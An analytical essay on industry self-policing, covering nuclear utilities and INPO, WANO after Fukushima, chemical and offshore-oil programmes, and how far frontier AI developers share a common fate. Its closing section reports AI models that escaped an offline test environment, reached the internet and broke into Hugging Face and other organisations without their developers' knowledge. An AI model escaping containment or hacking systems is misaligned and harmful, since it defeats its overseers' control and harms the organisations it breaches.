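| The industry has 5 firms, not 50 | $10 million | $10 million | Exactly break-even |
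| An accident costs each other firm $5 million | $10 million | $1.2 million | No |

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Reddy, in an online essay on insurance and safety, points out that a firm has little reason to spend more on safety once the possible damages exceed what it could pay. In the second row, this limit raises the laggard's shortfall from $10 million to $15 million, so its peers have to put more pressure on it.

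Cutting one plant's annual accident risk by half a percentage point is a large reduction, equal to one accident every 200 years. A very poor performer could have that much risk to remove, since NRC analysts put Davis-Besse's chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000 for the year before its shutdown. A typical plant has far less, and the third row suggests that its peers would gain too little to justify $20 million. Shared fate is therefore mainly a reason to work on the worst plants, where INPO concentrated its efforts.

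The example leaves out the possibility that the laggard's customers would move to the other firms after an accident. If those customers were worth $600 million to each rival, every rival would come out $100 million ahead and have no reason to prevent the accident. The example also leaves out the public's losses, except where they cost the firms money. Even a perfectly organised industry would buy only as much safety as paid for itself, which could be less than the people living near the plants would want.

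### Free riders

A shared reputation invites free-riding because firms benefit from it whether or not they helped earn it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, defines self-regulation as providing public goods beyond what the law requires, and public goods are hard to fund voluntarily. In the invented industry, a careful firm that refused to pay its $1 million would still get its $2.5 million benefit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts damage to an industry's collective reputation among the collective action problems that lead firms to take too little care. On this view, shared fate weakens a firm's incentive to take care, so it is odd to cite it as the reason self-policing works.

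Shared fate explains why firms would want somebody to enforce good behaviour, but not how they get an enforcer. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of the chemical industry, calls the classic remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on". Most firms may be willing to comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the minority to comply too.

Every utility joined INPO in 1980. Ellis attributes this to an ultimatum that membership was mandatory and to a single strong leader, Lee. INPO's staff also did most of the confronting, so an executive did not have to challenge a peer whose company he might need to buy power from.

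That dealt with companies that might not pay, but a company can pay its dues and ignore the advice, as Philadelphia Electric largely did. Remaining a member was easy, while reform meant admitting that the company's own leaders were the problem. Peer pressure must also overcome this kind of free-riding to be worth much.

### A reason to hide trouble

If one company's scandal hurts all the others, they may prefer that nobody hears about it. Critics could point to the $4 billion lawsuit that General Public Utilities, Metropolitan Edison's parent company, brought against Babcock and Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor. A trial was likely to bring a long public argument about why Babcock and Wilcox's warning after Davis-Besse had never reached its customers.

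The two companies settled on 24 January 1983, in the middle of the trial. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983), Babcock and Wilcox agreed to give rebates of up to $37 million on equipment and services over ten years, which the utility said it would spend on the cleanup. The rebates were worth less than 1 percent of the claim, and to collect them, the utility had to keep buying from the company it had sued. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, puts the figure at $47 million and cannot understand why the utility accepted so little. It may have done so because both companies needed people to trust reactors of this design, since the utility was still trying to restart Unit 1.

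Although the case was settled, NRC staff read the trial record at the chairman's request, including about 7,400 pages of testimony and 478 exhibits. The utility had finished presenting its case by then. The staff found nothing that significantly changed their understanding of the accident. One point about Unit 1's emergency procedures might have been significant, but the utility had already changed those procedures.

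The staff did not read the many depositions and exhibits that never came before the court, although the utility offered to provide them. They reasoned that both companies had a legal duty to report any new safety information. That is weak reassurance, because one of the companies had let the Davis-Besse warning stall in its own offices. The staff also mentioned that the trial had revealed a management audit Metropolitan Edison made of the plant in February 1976, three years before the accident. The trial was making private documents public when the companies settled, but the evidence does not show that they settled to hide something.

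Duquesne Light's suit against Westinghouse over the steam generators at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania raises the same concern. The utility alleged fraud and defective design, but a jury found for Westinghouse. Public Citizen's *Public Interest Groups Reach Settlement to Unseal Court Documents* reports that the jury never saw some of the utility's key evidence, and that campaigners had to negotiate before the public could read it.

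The reply is that shared fate gives companies a reason to hide trouble from the public but not from one another. In the invented industry, the other 49 firms want to know which one is the laggard. INPO's confidential event reports depend on companies telling one another what they would hide from the public. This reasoning holds for the 49, but the laggard has its own reasons to keep quiet. Austin, for example, resisted letting INPO read the Peach Bottom interviews.

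### The insurance pool that came first

People who explain INPO by shared fate often mean that reactor operators are tied together financially. Under the Price-Anderson pool, every operator has to help pay for public damage from an accident at any operator's reactor. Reddy writes that INPO emerged partly because operators realised that another company's negligence could cost them money. Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and says its meaning sank in only after Three Mile Island.

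The timing is a problem for this explanation. The original Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government $500 million. Congress added the pool in *Public Law 94-197*, which President Ford signed on December 31, 1975. The law's stated purpose was to phase out the government's share, and it contains no provision for companies to monitor one another. After an accident that used up the private insurance, each operator would owe a "deferred premium" for each of its large reactors. The operators were therefore already insuring one another when the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, but nobody passed on the warning, and the industry founded INPO only after Three Mile Island.

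Defenders of the explanation can answer that the sum was too small to notice. The law limited the premium to $5 million a reactor. Under that limit, each of the other firms in the invented industry would gain $25,000 a year from the laggard's reform instead of $2.5 million (last row of the table). The government also still carried part of the risk. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the NRC, explains that the government's share disappeared only in November 1982, when the agency licensed the 80th large reactor. By then, 80 premiums of $5 million and $160 million of private insurance added up to the full $560 million.

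The accident did not draw on the pool either. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for Three Mile Island, and they had $140 million available before the other operators would have owed anything. Executives in 1979 were frightened by the damage to their own plants' prospects, which had little to do with the pool.

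The Price-Anderson pool, through which reactor owners share the cost of an accident, matters much more now. Congress raised the limit on what an owner can owe to $63 million a reactor in 1988, eight years after INPO was founded, and it is now about $158 million. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly ceiling of $24.7 million for each reactor, so a full payment would take more than six years. A company with 20 reactors could owe over $3 billion for another company's accident. The pool may help explain why the utilities have kept INPO, but not why they founded it. Their insurance through NEIL ties them together in a similar way.

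The 1975 law also suggests that favorable conditions are not enough to make an industry police itself. In the mid-1970s American utilities already had fixed plants, separate territories, a shared public and a federal regulator, but they did not police one another until an accident showed them what they stood to lose. Ellis listed that accident first among the ways the nuclear industry differs from others. It may belong beside the six conditions, since executives will not change their behavior because of a danger they do not believe in.

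### How much the regulator contributed

Rees himself did not think shared fate was enough. In *Industry Self-Regulation*, Gunningham and Rees (1997) defend self-regulation against economists, who they think concentrate on individual rather than group behaviour, and theorists of regulation, who they think dismissed it too early. They give weight to "industrial morality", roughly an industry's shared ideas about how a responsible company behaves. The invented example leaves this out. But they also hold that outside pressure matters, and that the threat of government regulation was essential to making self-regulation effective.

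The case for their view is strong. At Peach Bottom, the directors acted on Pate's letter while the NRC was keeping both reactors shut. Extending the example of the laggard shows why a regulator matters so much. The Millstone shutdown cost Northeast roughly $365 million in replacement power alone. If neglect gave the laggard a one-in-twenty chance each year of a shutdown like that, extra care would save it, on average, about another $18 million a year. That is well over the $10 million it was short, so it would choose care without any pressure from its peers.

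This only works if the regulator can recognise neglect before an accident. The essay *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) argues that management plays a key part in nuclear accidents and that the NRC is poorly equipped to judge it, and describes the industry as a formidable opponent of intrusive regulation. But utilities let INPO's evaluators judge their managers, perhaps because INPO could not fine them and perhaps because they expected worse from the NRC if they refused. William Reilly, who co-chaired the federal commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO's system a complement to government, not a substitute for it, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

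The regulator also creates much of the shared fate, because the NRC imposed the closures of 1979 and the inspections after 2002 on other owners. Public opinion also hurt the utilities, but mostly by making new reactors harder to build, not by closing existing ones. Without an agency able to shut a plant, American operators would have had a weaker threat to use against a lagging operator and less to fear from an accident at its plant.

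## Attempts to extend the model: WANO, chemicals, offshore oil and the reactor start-ups of 2026

In the subtitle of his 2015 talk, Ellis asked why self-regulation works for American reactors and why nobody can replicate it. He named medicine, refining, and oil and gas exploration among the industries that had looked into it. Reactor operators outside the United States, chemical makers and offshore drillers have all tried some version of self-regulation after a disaster, and INPO itself is now trying to recruit companies that want to build new kinds of reactor. The table compares each attempt with the six conditions for self-policing.

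| Condition | WANO | Chemical makers | Offshore drillers | Reactor start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident harms the others | Yes, but unevenly across countries | Yes, through reputation | Yes, for some months in 2010 | Probably, but established operators have more to lose |
| Firms cannot leave or set themselves apart | Mostly | No, most never joined | Partly | No |
| Firms do not compete for customers | Mostly | No | Partly | No |
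| Firms can see one another's conduct | Poorly before 2011 | No, they graded themselves until 2002 | Partly | Not yet |
| A sanction that hurts | Weak | None in use | Weak | Perhaps insurance, later |
| A regulator behind them | Depends on the country | Yes, but not for the industry's own codes | Yes | Yes, but it is cutting inspections |

### A worldwide INPO

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Operators elsewhere reached the same conclusion that American utilities had reached after Three Mile Island, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Every company that runs a commercial reactor is a member.

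WANO borrowed INPO's main method, sending teams of experienced people from other operators to review plants. INPO evaluated each American plant about every two years, while WANO aimed for one review of each plant every six years and did not require members to accept reviews until 2006. Blandford and May argue that WANO had no real authority and so mostly shared information, which they call necessary but not sufficient. WANO also had no financial incentive to offer, whereas insurers and investors use INPO's ratings.

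In August 2011, WANO's managing director, George Felgate, reported in slides for a talk to nuclear students, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), that 21 power stations were overdue for a review, some after gaps of 10 to 13 years. About 30 reactors never sent in event reports, although WANO asked for only one per reactor each year. Of the most important events of 2010, 62 percent involved lessons that operators elsewhere had already learned and written up. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the world's plants had not closed, whereas in the United States the weakest reactors had improved the most in the decade after Three Mile Island.

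### What reviewers had told TEPCO

On 11 March 2011, five months before Felgate's talk, an earthquake and tsunami cut off nearly all power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Outside bodies had already reviewed the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), many times. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), WANO had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice, the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant once, the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant twice and the company's head office once. The Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, an industry body, had reviewed each Fukushima plant twice. The International Atomic Energy Agency had visited Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa but never Fukushima Daiichi.

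These teams found things to improve, mainly in operations, maintenance and radiation control, and TEPCO says it acted on each item. But a lesson about radiation control was not shared beyond the radiation control staff. Some review or audit was always under way, and employees felt that follow-up visits got in the way of their jobs. They concentrated on avoiding findings and on disposing neatly of any they received. This account is TEPCO's own, written while outsiders were accusing it of making excuses, and it is more damaging than it needed to be.

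The reviewers also had little reason to examine the plant's flood defences, because WANO reviewed how people ran a plant, and whether the design could survive a flood was outside its scope. INPO (2012), in a study that TEPCO had requested, described the Fukushima plants before the earthquake as in good condition, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. An experienced visitor would notice these things, but they did not protect the plant from the tsunami that destroyed it.

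TEPCO had some warning of its own in 1991, when a corroded pipe at Daiichi's Unit 1 leaked seawater into a room with an emergency diesel generator and the reactor stayed shut for two months. TEPCO put the emergency power equipment for its newer reactors in separate places, but left the older units as they were because many of its staff thought changing them would cost too much. The tsunami later disabled the equipment at several of those older units at once. Blandford and May write that people had anticipated TEPCO's flood and disregarded it. As at Davis-Besse, peer reviewers would have needed to question something that the plant's staff had stopped questioning.

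The regulator was weak too. In 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament concluded that TEPCO strongly influenced the agencies overseeing it and shifted responsibility to them when things went wrong. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which looked back at the accident after ten years, quotes that verdict in its criticism of TEPCO's management. Japan's agencies could act when embarrassed, as in 2002, when TEPCO admitted mishandling inspection records after its supplier General Electric had reported two cases. The president and five executives resigned, and the regulator suspended one reactor for a year. The extra paperwork that followed taught staff to satisfy the inspectors but did not lead them to reconsider the design.

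Felgate asked his students "Did WANO fail?" in 2011 and again in 2012. He did not answer the question in his slides, but he conceded that WANO had concentrated on preventing accidents and done less about limiting them. The slides also list earlier warnings about natural hazards, including a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999, a tsunami at Madras in India in 2004 and an earthquake at TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. WANO never claimed to review flood defences, but it has less excuse for the overdue reviews and the 30 silent reactors, which fell short of its own targets.

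### How WANO tightened its reviews

Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, WANO set up a commission chaired by Tom Mitchell, the head of Ontario Power Generation. WANO's members unanimously accepted its proposals in Shenzhen in October 2011. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) lists twelve changes. Teams would visit every four years instead of every six, and would also examine emergency planning, severe accident management, used fuel storage and some aspects of design. WANO would review every member's head office within six years, and it would start grading what it found. When it announced the wider scope, WANO said that a future accident "is possible, however remote" (World Nuclear News, *Moves to strengthen WANO*).

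The news digest *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) adds that WANO would impose sanctions for non-compliance. NS Energy reported that the new schedule required the Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres to hire more staff, but did not list the Atlanta centre. WANO later agreed to count INPO's reviews of American head offices as equivalent to its own after observing several of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

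These reforms made WANO more like INPO, with shorter gaps between visits, a grade and attention to senior leaders. They could not give every country a strong regulator, and they did not remove the temptation to hide problems. In February 2012, four months after the vote in Shenzhen, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its alternating-current power for 12 minutes during a refuelling because someone made an error, one backup generator failed to start, and the other was out for maintenance. The station manager concealed the event from the regulator and from his own head office. In a survey that May, only 23 percent of the plant's staff answered positively when asked whether safety came first.

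Fukushima also showed that the mutual hostage condition works unevenly across borders. By August 2012, 48 Japanese reactors were shut, most of them owned by companies that had nothing to do with Daiichi. Germany decided to close all its reactors. Elsewhere the industry kept growing, and Felgate listed "rapid growth" among WANO's challenges that year. A Japanese utility therefore had far more to lose from TEPCO's failings than a Chinese one, though both belonged to WANO on the same terms.

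### Responsible Care and the chemical makers

An accident also transformed the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with Responsible Care, a programme it made a condition of membership.

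The programme has ten principles and six codes, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, with more than 100 recommended practices. The codes required members to work on reducing waste but set no targets, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. For the programme's first decade, nobody outside the company had to check these assessments. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

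Responsible Care is a good test of whether such gentle pressure is enough, because most chemical companies never joined. Researchers could therefore compare members with non-members, which INPO's universal membership rules out. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) made this comparison using federal data on toxic chemical releases from 1987 to 1996. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

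King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because some do far more harm per pound than others. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual releases and that norm, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. They tested whether members' scores improved faster than non-members'.

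In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, by a statistically significant margin. A second analysis, which compared each company with itself over time to remove lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect in either direction. Because of the second result, King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they think both results count against the claim that it helped. They also found that companies dirtier than normal for their branch were more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some wanted the programme's reputation more than its advice.

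The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, and the cuts sped up after 1990. The members' rate of improvement stayed about the same, so the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. Responsible Care may have made activists and regulators look harder at the companies that had not joined. King and Lenox suggest another possibility, that members reported their releases more carefully, looked dirtier in 1990 than they were and had less left to cut. Their models explain only a small part of why some companies improved and others did not. The data cover routine pollution, so they provide little evidence on whether members became less likely to have another Bhopal.

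Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought the earlier study could not show whether the programme worked, because companies choose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems sign up for help, members will look worse even if the programme works. The second analysis was meant to correct for this, but it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, and on a measure of output that many plants reported poorly.

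They predicted whether a company would join from facts about its *other* plants. If local politics forces a company to clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its plant in Louisiana does not pollute less as a result. Differences in membership that arise this way should be unrelated to the Louisiana plant's own pollution problem. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they again found no reduction that they could credit to the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants released 7 to 9 percent more toxic air pollution for their size than comparable plants. Since the average plant was cutting its releases by 6 percent a year, joining set a plant back by roughly a year. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not spread to the company's other plants, which is doubtful in a well-run company, though they tested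 this assumption.

Two studies using different methods found that Responsible Care did not cut members' pollution while members assessed themselves. From 2002 the programme had outside certification, which King and Lenox had expected and thought might "finally" let it achieve its promise. Both studies' data end before then, so neither shows whether outside certification reduced pollution.

King and Lenox attribute the contrast with INPO mainly to sanctions. They quote Rees's phrase for the NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and think that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders. Chemical companies had a regulator, but it enforced pollution law, not the industry's codes. King and Lenox also argue that fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, while a chemical company's pollution hurts other chemical companies only if the public notices. A trade association can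 therefore protect its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities also shared a reputation, but after 1979 they feared that a meltdown would ruin it again, and publicity could not hide one.

### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig and killing eleven people. The resulting oil spill was the worst offshore spill in American history. The government halted deepwater drilling for several months, which idled companies that had done nothing wrong, much as the reactor closures of 1979 had.

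President Obama appointed a commission, which invited two INPO officials to a meeting in August 2010. Nuclear executives promoted the model. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told a reporter that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal units. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said, according to Claims Journal. He thought an oil industry equivalent would have spread lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

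The commission agreed, and its final report of January 2011 urged the industry to establish a private body to develop, adopt and enforce standards of excellence, supplementing government oversight. It titled its chapter on this "Safety is not proprietary", in answer to the objection that rivals cannot share what they know. But it recognized that rigs work in more varied conditions and with more varied technology than the country's 104 reactors did, and that the companies might need an exemption from antitrust law, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*.

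There was also an awkward question about who would run it. The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote most of the industry's technical standards, but the commission said API's reliability as a standard-setter "is compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist", in a passage reprinted in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*. It added that API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because those rules could raise costs.

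API rejected the premise that one accident reflected on the whole industry. *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), which API published on the day of the report, quotes Erik Milito, one of its directors, complaining that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". Nuclear executives had said nearly the opposite in 1979. Selby described all of nuclear power as on trial for one company's accident. An industry that regards an accident as one firm's failure has no particular reason to inspect its other firms.

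In 2011 API founded the Center for Offshore Safety in Houston. The centre works mainly on safety management systems, the procedures a company uses to identify its hazards and check that its controls work. It accredits the outside firms that audit these systems and publishes members' pooled incident data. Federal rules require offshore operators to have such systems and to undergo audits, so the centre's work supports regulation somewhat as INPO's accreditation of training does. The centre offers more than Responsible Care did in its first decade.

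The centre still falls well short of INPO. Its auditors check whether a company has a system and follows it, while INPO's evaluators judge how well people do the work and give the plant a grade that its rivals' chief executives will see. The centre also belongs to API, whose dual role the commission had criticised, whereas the nuclear utilities had given lobbying to a separate organisation.

Part of the explanation is that oil companies bid against one another for the right to drill, and what they know about the rock, and how to drill it cheaply, can decide who wins. A visiting engineer from a rival would learn some of that. Competition for customers is perhaps not a factor, because an oil company sells at the world price however well its neighbour drills, much as a reactor sells into a wholesale market. Another obstacle is that several companies share the work. The National Academies' *Macondo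 Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that an operating company assembles drilling contractors, service companies and consultants for each well. At Deepwater Horizon, BP was the operator, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton cemented the well. INPO can take a bad grade to one chief executive, but on a rig it would have to work out which of several was responsible, and each would have a reason to blame the others.

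Oil companies did cooperate on spill equipment, which they could share without letting competitors watch them work. After the spill they created two ventures to supply equipment for capping a runaway well. The commission approved, but warned that the equipment would deal with "only the next Deepwater Horizon-type spill", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

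### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO's newest difficulty is within the nuclear industry itself. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build small or unconventional reactors in the United States, and most have never built one. The Department of Energy runs a pilot programme for some of them, under President Trump's goal of starting fission in new reactors by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

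He asked all of them about their plans. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. Aalo's adviser, Jimmy Glotfelty, said that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors needed careful thought, and that it was too early to commit until the company understood how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Aalo would use INPO's good practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, said that the newcomers in general are businesses and question any cost that does not add to profit. He said that because they have never run a plant, they have not seen how INPO might save them money.

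Some of this reluctance is reasonable. INPO built its criteria around large conventional reactors, and a company that has only a design has no control room to evaluate. The one-in-nine figure also overstates the reluctance, because it leaves out start-ups outside the pilot. INPO's supplier programme had 11 companies, including Westinghouse and newcomers such as TerraPower, X-energy and NuScale. Seven more had signed confidentiality agreements and five were in early talks. Place, the INPO executive, said these companies made up most of the front-runners, and that the few INPO had not yet spoken to included some of the pilot companies.

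His main argument to the others was the old one that an accident at any reactor would endanger the whole industry. He also invited them onto a committee that advises INPO on new plants, and said INPO had helped a next-generation reactor in China get started. Last Energy agreed that contact would increase. Training may draw some companies to INPO, because many developers now plan to own their plants instead of selling them to a utility and will need trained operators. Insurers may bring in more, because they consult INPO's standards.

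An accident at a start-up's first reactor, though, could cost the owners of some ninety existing ones a great deal, while the start-up could lose only what its investors had put in. The established operators therefore have the stronger reason to want the start-ups inside INPO, but they have less to threaten them with than Lee had in 1980. The utilities he dealt with already owned reactors, had just watched one melt, and expected the NRC to punish anybody who stayed out. The start-ups also compete for the same investors and customers, and their designs are what they have to sell.

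On the White House's instructions, the NRC is moving staff from oversight to licensing and plans fewer inspections of power plants. Nieh, its chairman, defends this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. His argument is reasonable for existing plants, given their record and INPO's scrutiny of them, but that culture developed while the NRC was inspecting closely. It is weaker still for companies that have not joined INPO. Nieh acknowledged to Camacho that whether they would join was still under discussion.

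The government has since made things still easier for new reactors. In August the Energy Department added 13 projects to another of its programmes, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *NRIC selects new Nuclear Energy Launch Pad participants to boost nuclear energy* (2026). In September Nieh defended removing the ALARA rule, which required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they were already under the legal limit. He argues in POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026) that clear, graded thresholds will replace vague expectations without lowering standards. Thresholds are easier to enforce, but ALARA was one of the few federal rules that, like INPO, pushed plants to keep improving after they had met the minimum.

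On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use test data from reactors demonstrated under the Energy Department or the military (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Five days later, Patel (2026) reported in *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* that Antares, one of the two companies that had not answered Camacho, had signed a multi-year fuel agreement and was advancing through the Energy Department's review of a reactor meant to produce electricity. Its fuel supplier, BWX Technologies, is in INPO's programme. A start-up can take all these steps without joining INPO, and Camacho's count from April is still the latest figure for how many have joined.

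## Are frontier AI developers hostages of one another?

Several writers have applied Rees's idea to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, and that the nuclear industry offers them a blueprint for regulating themselves. But "hostages" can describe two different situations, and only one explains why the utilities accepted INPO.

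### A race or a shared fate

Bhardwaj mainly describes a race. If one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take that as permission to do the same. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that commercial pressure is one reason they continue.

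Rees meant that one company's accident would damage all the others. A utility in Ohio lost nothing when a utility in Pennsylvania neglected its training, unless an accident followed. A firm in a race loses ground as soon as a rival cuts corners, whether or not anything goes wrong. It would therefore like its rivals slowed down whether or not they were careful, so they would have good reason to distrust any inspector it sent. Firms in a race need an agreement that binds all of them at once, and each would gain by quietly breaking it. A race by itself gives them no reason to police one another as the utilities did.

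Bhardwaj warns that the AI companies could lose credibility and face legal consequences. He mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and fears that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a city's water supply.

### The argument for an "AI Three Mile Island"

Trout makes a fuller case that AI developers share a fate in Rees's sense. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI systems, and recommends compulsory insurance. The company did not pay for his research, but it would presumably benefit if governments required such insurance.

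Trout argues that competition already pushes firms to stop their chatbots from making things up, because users soon notice the fault, published tests compare how often the leading models do it, and a firm that fixes it wins customers. But outsiders have little idea how well a firm has guarded against a rare disaster, so one firm's catastrophe could ruin every firm's reputation. Trout thinks the industry could then shrink or collapse into a new "AI winter", a long period in which the field loses funding and interest. He concedes that no such accident has happened, and he relies mainly on what happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

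He sees two obstacles to preventing it. One is the free-riding that comes with any shared reputation. The other is the "unilateralist's curse", which would arise even among developers who cared only about the public good. Suppose five well-meaning firms each consider releasing the same kind of dangerous model, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23 percent. With ten firms it is about 40 percent. If the five firms decided by majority vote, the chance of release would fall to about 0.1 percent.

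These invented figures hold only if the firms make mistakes independently. Firms that use similar training methods and safety tests would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would add less danger, but a vote would also offer less protection. At Davis-Besse the owner, the regulator and the industry's experts all expected dry acid to do no harm, so polling them would not have found the hole.

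People outside the insurance industry have made the same comparison. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed to Fukushima's effect on reactor programmes in Japan and Germany. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) drew eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and concluded that voluntary industry bodies could help make AI safer by using the firms' own expertise. That is a reason to cooperate even if the firms are not hostages of one another. Two of the paper's seven recommendations are for national regulators, so it does not rely on industry alone.

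### Who paid for the break-in of July 2026

The first of the six conditions for self-policing is that one firm's accident badly harms the others. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The models got out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees did not direct the attack and did not know about it for several days. The models also breached a customer at a second technology company, according to *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026). Before the end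 of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations (Mousicos, 2026: *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

The legal consequences have been faced by the companies whose models did the damage. California sued OpenAI alone on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic investigation would concern break-ins by its own models, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's accident hurt a rival, unless the first disclosure led to closer scrutiny of Anthropic.

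US officials had also restricted or delayed models from both companies that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They acted because they feared what the models could do in a cyberattack, not in response to the break-in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported both interventions on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in. The episode shows that worry about one company's model can soon extend to another's.

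The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came closest to being hostages. They had no part in the break-in, but some feared that the government would respond by banning their products. Within days, many of them signed an open letter against a ban, and on 27 July a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced an alliance to build open tools for defending computer systems. These companies seemed to share a fate with OpenAI, but they responded by lobbying and building products rather than by asking to inspect it. The utilities had stronger grounds for fear in 1979, because the NRC closed the other Babcock and Wilcox reactors.

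Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it filed to go public in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In mid-August, two weeks after Anthropic admitted its own break-ins, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that Anthropic was reportedly planning a $2 trillion listing. Nobody had paid that price, but a company that expected investors to flee would hardly plan to list at about twice its earlier valuation.

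Anthropic appears to think that the industry shares a reputation. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, wrote that Anthropic's prospectus would list public hostility towards AI and its data centres as a key risk. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought that Anthropic's models going rogue could bring the company lawsuits, tighter regulation and slower sales. A regulator might well apply tighter rules to every developer.

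The July break-in did too little damage to settle what a disaster would do. It resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 more than the accident at Three Mile Island, except that the whole AI industry heard about the break-in within weeks. Utilities did not begin policing one another after Davis-Besse either.

### Telling one developer from another

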